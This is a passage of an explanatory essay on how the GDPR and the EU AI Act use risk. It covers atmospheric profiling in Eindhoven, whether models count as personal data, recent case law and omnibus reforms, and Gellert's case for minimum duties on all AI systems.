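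Galič imagines a couple quarrelling outside a bar, shouting and breaking a glass. The system registers the noise, but the street is fairly empty, the weather is clear and tweets about the area are neutral, so it rates the risk as low. The lights begin to pulse slowly, the couple calm down and nobody calls the police. The system has influenced them without having to identify them.

| What the project used or produced | Does the GDPR apply? | What follows |
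|---|---|---|
| Video with blurred faces, and Wi-Fi signals from phones | Yes, according to Galič | The controller needs a legal ground, must inform visitors and secure the data, and may need a DPIA |
| Weather, average sound levels, weekly beer sales and rubbish | Probably not, because they identify nobody | No duties to minimise the data or give people access |
| The rating of the atmosphere and the change in lighting | Disputed, but probably not | No right to object to the profiling or contest its result |

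Lawyers disagree about the last row. Some argue that a profile built from anonymous data falls outside data protection law. Others, including the Council of Europe in a 2010 recommendation, hold that people become identifiable once someone applies a profile to them. Galič and Gellert consider the second argument weaker in Stratumseind, because the lights affect everyone on the street without singling anyone out. They call this "atmospheric profiling" and conclude that it still puts rights at risk and needs regulation.

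The seriousness of the gap depends partly on whether such systems work. The project's manager said the effect of the lighting was hardly measurable. Galič suggests that a nudge that is the same for everybody cannot exploit a particular person's weaknesses. If so, a more effective system would probably have to target individuals, which would bring it under the GDPR. The police alerts are more troubling, since an officer's arrival can have consequences for people on the street even if the system never identified them.

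### The case for a broad reading

Nadezhda Purtova, then at Tilburg University, thought the law could reach much further. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) argued that in a world full of sensors, any information can relate to a person through its purpose or effect, and that identification keeps getting easier. Even weather data could then be personal data. She welcomed this breadth because she thought data that can affect people should trigger some protection, but she worried that nobody could comply with all the GDPR's duties if they applied to everything. In the long run, she wanted to abandon the distinction between personal and non-personal data and vary the level of protection instead.

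That would close the gap in Stratumseind, but legislators would need a criterion for how much protection to give. Risk is the obvious candidate, though using it would bring back the difficulties of scoring risk that controllers already face in DPIAs.

The broad reading of personal data is strongest for inferences. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. By the same reasoning, a prediction that a particular patient will need urgent care is personal data, even though a model produced it and it appeared in no record. This limits what Gellert can claim, because the law does cover some of the knowledge that machine learning creates, whatever one thinks of the resulting duties.

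It is harder to say whether the model itself is personal data. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, discussed two kinds of attack from security research. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about people in its training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given person's data were used for training. Veale and his co-authors argued that models vulnerable to such attacks might count as personal data, so that rights such as access and erasure would apply to them.

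### The law in late 2026

The EDPB took a similar view in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and that users could obtain such data through their queries, even by accident. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer therefore has to estimate a risk to find out whether the GDPR applies to its model. The title of Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon's *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* sums up this approach.

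The opinion also gives developers a reason to make models anonymous. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the breach may make later use unlawful too. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, though it still applies to any new personal data users enter.

The EDPB's test supports Gellert's diagnosis to some extent. It treats the model as a source from which someone might retrieve old records, and retrieval is again the communication of existing information. A model could pass the test and still make poor predictions about new patients. The GDPR would cover those predictions, but the finding of anonymity is not evidence of their quality.

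Since a September 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, whether data are personal depends more on who holds them. *EDPS v SRB* concerned comments by shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency responsible for failing banks, replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters. The Board could identify them, so it had to tell them about the possible transfer when it collected the comments.

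A company that receives coded hospital records might likewise be able to train a model on them without processing personal data, but only if it had no realistic way of identifying the patients. That condition is hard to meet when the records are detailed. The hospital would still have to inform the patients.

In November 2025, the Commission tried to write this approach into the GDPR's definition as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the change, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, and it would not become personal data merely because a later recipient could. Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Deja vu in data protection*, finds the text very similar to the Court's but says that it strikes at the heart of data protection law. The clause on later recipients seems to go further than the case law, under which data can be personal for an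 organisation that passes them to someone able to identify the person.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the new definition, and the member states did so in October 2026. White reports that the Council's position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, complained that the reform had moved in entirely the wrong direction. The European Parliament still has a say, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

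Keeping the definition of personal data would not necessarily make training models harder for AI developers. Tomas Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that the Council also wants to open up personal data for AI training. Under its position, a developer that trains a model on identifiable people's records would still be processing personal data, but would face fewer legal obstacles.

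## How does the AI Act use risk, and what does Gellert object to?

The GDPR applies to a machine learning system only where the system involves personal data. The AI Act covers the system whatever data it uses, and most of its rules depend on what the system is for. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, whereas the GDPR does not define the term. But a company rarely has to calculate either the probability or the severity to find out whether the main rules apply, because legislators have already sorted most uses of AI into categories.

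### The categories and the high-risk duties

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements before companies may sell them. For chatbots and some other systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal-risk, and the Act hardly regulates it.

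A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Gellert's arguments mostly concern Annex III, where the danger is often to people's rights and hard to measure.

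Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for errors and bias, document the design, and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Before the sale, it must check that the system meets the requirements. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside body to do this check, and providers of the others do it themselves. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it.

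### Gellert's comparison with the GDPR

Gellert compared the Commission's April 2021 proposal with the GDPR in an article subtitled *Business as usual?* in the *Journal of Ethics and Legal Technologies* (2021). Guido Gorgoni (2021) summarises the argument in the introduction to the same issue, *Identity and Citizenship in the Algorithmic Society*.

According to Gorgoni, Gellert finds that the two laws use risk for different purposes. In the GDPR, the level of risk determines how much a controller has to do, while in the AI Act proposal it determined which systems needed regulating at all. They also estimate risk differently. The GDPR uses properties of the processing, such as its scale, as a proxy for danger, while the proposal looked at harms that people might suffer or had already suffered.

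Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 50 jobs. It buys a tool that scores each CV, and its recruiters read only the top 200. A landlord buys a similar tool to predict which applicants for a flat would move out within a year.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the CV tool high-risk? | It scores thousands of people, which are features of the processing | Recruitment is on the Annex III list, because people could lose a job or suffer discrimination |
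| Who decided that? | The supermarket, when it checked whether it needed a DPIA | Legislators, when they wrote the list |
| Who has most of the duties? | The supermarket, as controller | The software company, as provider |
| What about the landlord's tool? | The same basic duties apply, and probably a DPIA | The use is not on the list, so almost no duties apply |

The last row shows why Gellert's distinction matters. When someone misjudges the level of risk, people lose much more protection under the AI Act than under the GDPR. If the landlord wrongly concludes that the processing isn't high-risk and skips the DPIA, the GDPR still requires a legal ground, accurate data and honest information for applicants. But under the AI Act, none of the high-risk requirements apply to a dangerous use that legislators leave off the Annex III list.

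Gellert doesn't think the two laws are complete opposites. The proposal looks like command and control, with fixed rules for listed systems, but Gorgoni reports that Gellert considered the contrast less sharp when the articles are read together with the recitals. Both laws protect fundamental rights, and measuring a danger to those rights requires judgment more than statistics.

The CV tool supports this qualification. Suppose it wrongly leaves out 6% of qualified men and 9% of qualified women. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and measures against bias, but it doesn't specify whether a three-percentage-point gap is acceptable. The software company has to decide and justify its answer, much as a controller does in a DPIA. The two methods of estimating risk also overlap, since the 2024 text requires the Commission to consider factors including the nature and amount of the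 data when it adds uses to Annex III.

### Who decides what counts as high-risk?

Gellert's main objection is that what counts as high-risk depends on the regulator's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept. A cautious regulator will include some harmless systems, and a more relaxed one will leave out some dangerous ones. The classification also depends on context and can change over time.

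Two regulators could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a system is high-risk. Suppose the requirements cost €30,000 for one system and would fully prevent a certain harm. A regulator who values that harm at €3 million should impose them once its probability exceeds 30,000 / 3,000,000, or 1%. One who values it at €300,000 should wait until the probability exceeds 10%. If the probability is 5%, the first will call the system high-risk and the second won't. More data about the probability wouldn't resolve this, because they disagree about how bad the harm is.

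The harms in Annex III are particularly hard to value. Like the risks of profiling, they are less open to scientific measurement than those in environmental and health law, as Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*

A political line can still be a good one, however. Speed limits also reflect how many deaths a society will accept, and elected legislators are the right people to choose them. Gellert would presumably agree, since his 2011 chapter on precaution called the acceptable level of risk an eminently political decision. His objection is stronger when applied to the systems below the line. If legislators can't be confident that they have found all the dangerous uses, it seems careless to leave those systems with almost no requirements.

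### Minimum protection for every AI system

Gellert proposed instead requiring all AI systems to provide an essential level of health, safety and fundamental rights protection. Providers would ensure this through their quality management systems rather than a full safety assessment. Gorgoni describes this proposal as closer to the precautionary principle, which the Commission's expert group on AI had recommended as a basis for the law.

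Under EU product safety law, every toy must meet essential safety requirements, even if nobody suspects it of being dangerous. Some campaigners wanted something similar for AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) asked for minimum transparency and human rights safeguards for all AI systems, with stricter ones as the risk increases.

The obvious problem with extending protection to all AI systems is cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. For a company with 20 AI systems, one of them high-risk, applying the full requirements to all 20 would raise the cost to between €477,000 and €808,000. Gellert, however, proposed lighter requirements. If basic protection cost a tenth as much per system, the other 19 would add about €45,000 to €77,000,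 nearly tripling the original cost. The true increase might be smaller because one quality management system can cover many products.

In its impact assessment, the European Commission (2021) considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems, but preferred to regulate high-risk systems and encourage voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. That comparison doesn't rule out lighter minimum requirements for all systems. Such requirements would also be easier to put into practice now than when Gellert wrote. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far for high-risk AI covers quality management, the instrument he wanted to use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, also lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system,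 an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms.

The definition of precaution that Gellert and his co-authors adopted in 2011 requires reasonable grounds for concern before the authorities act. The landlord's tool gives such grounds because it can deny people a home based on a guess about their future, while a spam filter gives very few. Precaution therefore makes a good case for minimum duties wherever AI is used to judge people or influence their behaviour, but a weaker one for covering all AI. Minimum duties for these uses could also cover the street lighting in Eindhoven that Gellert studied with Galič, which the GDPR probably doesn't cover.

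A minimum would not do away with risk appetite either. Legislators would still have to decide how demanding it should be, and a weak minimum might add little more than paperwork. The main advantage of a minimum is that a dangerous system would have a responsible provider, some documentation and a procedure for correcting faults even before anyone added it to a list.

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, presents the final law as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The outright bans fit that description. But they cover practices that legislators already considered unacceptable, whereas Gellert is concerned about dangers they haven't yet recognised.

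### What the 2024 text changed

Under the proposal, a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act lets a provider conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. This can apply, for example, when the system performs a narrow procedural task or only improves work that a person has already finished. A program that finds duplicate job applications could qualify for this exception. The CV tool can't, because it profiles applicants, and any listed system that profiles people is high-risk under the Act.

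This makes the Act more flexible, but it also increases the danger that worried Gellert. Providers now help decide whether their systems are high-risk, and they save money if the answer is no. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2026, however, the European Union dropped from the registration form the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public can no longer read the summary, which would have made doubtful cases easier to spot.

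A study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, published in December 2025, gives some reason to doubt these self-assessments. The agency interviewed people who develop, use or study AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. It found that they knew more about data protection and bias than about other rights, and often had no systematic way of assessing the wider risks. It recommended a narrow reading of the Article 6(3) exemptions and independent oversight of self-assessments. The interviews can't establish how common these gaps are, but they suggest that even well-meaning providers may miss a serious risk.

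The final Act also added a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, some deployers must describe whom a high-risk system will affect, what harm it might cause and what they will do if that harm occurs. This brings the Act closer to the GDPR, and a deployer can build on an existing DPIA. But the duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Under the 2024 text, a city council would have to assess the CV tool but the supermarket would not, even though rejection is no less harmful to the supermarket's applicants.

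The rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come closest to what Gellert wanted. These models have no single use, so the Act can't classify them with a list of uses. It instead requires basic documentation from nearly all their providers, with some exceptions for open-source models. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Like the GDPR's proxies, this threshold treats a property of the model as a sign of danger, without requiring evidence of harm.

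The adopted text has no comparable minimum for AI systems in general. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed general principles for all of them, but the final Act mentions these only in a recital. One duty covered every provider and deployer, who had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus softened this duty in 2026, so they now have to support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Gellert's objection to leaving most systems without minimum protection therefore still applies.

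### Should the Act rely more on risk, or less?

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, thinks the Act is not risk-based enough. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, he criticises the Act for not properly weighing risks against benefits, basing its categories on thin evidence and using fixed lists. He argues that, because of these lists, the Act regulates some harmless tools too strictly and some dangerous ones too little. For instance, an AI product used in healthcare may endanger patients and still escape the high-risk rules because it isn't legally a medical device.

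Ebers and Gellert agree that the boundary is partly arbitrary, but Ebers wants better evidence and more case-by-case classification, while Gellert wants the boundary to matter less. Their disagreement is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty. If regulators need good evidence before they call the landlord's tool high-risk, its tenants bear the risk while researchers collect it. If every provider must first show a basic level of safety, some harmless products will become more expensive or never appear. Gellert has the better case for tools that judge people, because evidence of discrimination is often hard to obtain without access to the system. Ebers has the better case for tools whose effects are easy to observe and reverse.

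Leufer and Hidvegi, who have both worked for the digital rights group Access Now, make a more fundamental criticism of the use of risk in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the Act's departure from the GDPR's rights-based approach weakens its protection of human rights. Gellert would not accept the contrast in that form, because he sees the GDPR as risk regulation too. But his alternative would give them part of what they want, because some protection would not depend on a risk category. Ebers also concedes that risk and rights fit together badly, for much the same reasons that others object to scoring rights in a DPIA.

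Dunn and De Gregorio focus more on who assesses the risk. They describe the GDPR as bottom-up, because controllers assess it, and the proposed AI Act as top-down, because legislators do. They think both laws try to balance innovation against the protection of rights. The top-down description fits the proposal better than the final Act, in which providers can use Article 6(3) to take their systems out of the high-risk category. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a chapter on the final law, objects that the law leaves key regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or redress.

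Someone also has to keep a top-down list up to date, and Cabral argues that the Act doesn't provide adequate ways to do so. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only if they fall within the existing eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. It might be able to add the landlord's tool by treating housing as an essential private service. Until it did, the high-risk requirements would not apply to the tool, even if landlords had wrongly rejected many tenants because of it.

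### When the high-risk rules will apply

No provider has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and many national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, which is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the reform mostly delayed the requirements and left their substance unchanged.

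If the software company first sells its CV tool in November 2027, before the high-risk requirements apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but the supermarket's tool has no such deadline. The supermarket's job applicants may have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law for as long as the old version stays in use.
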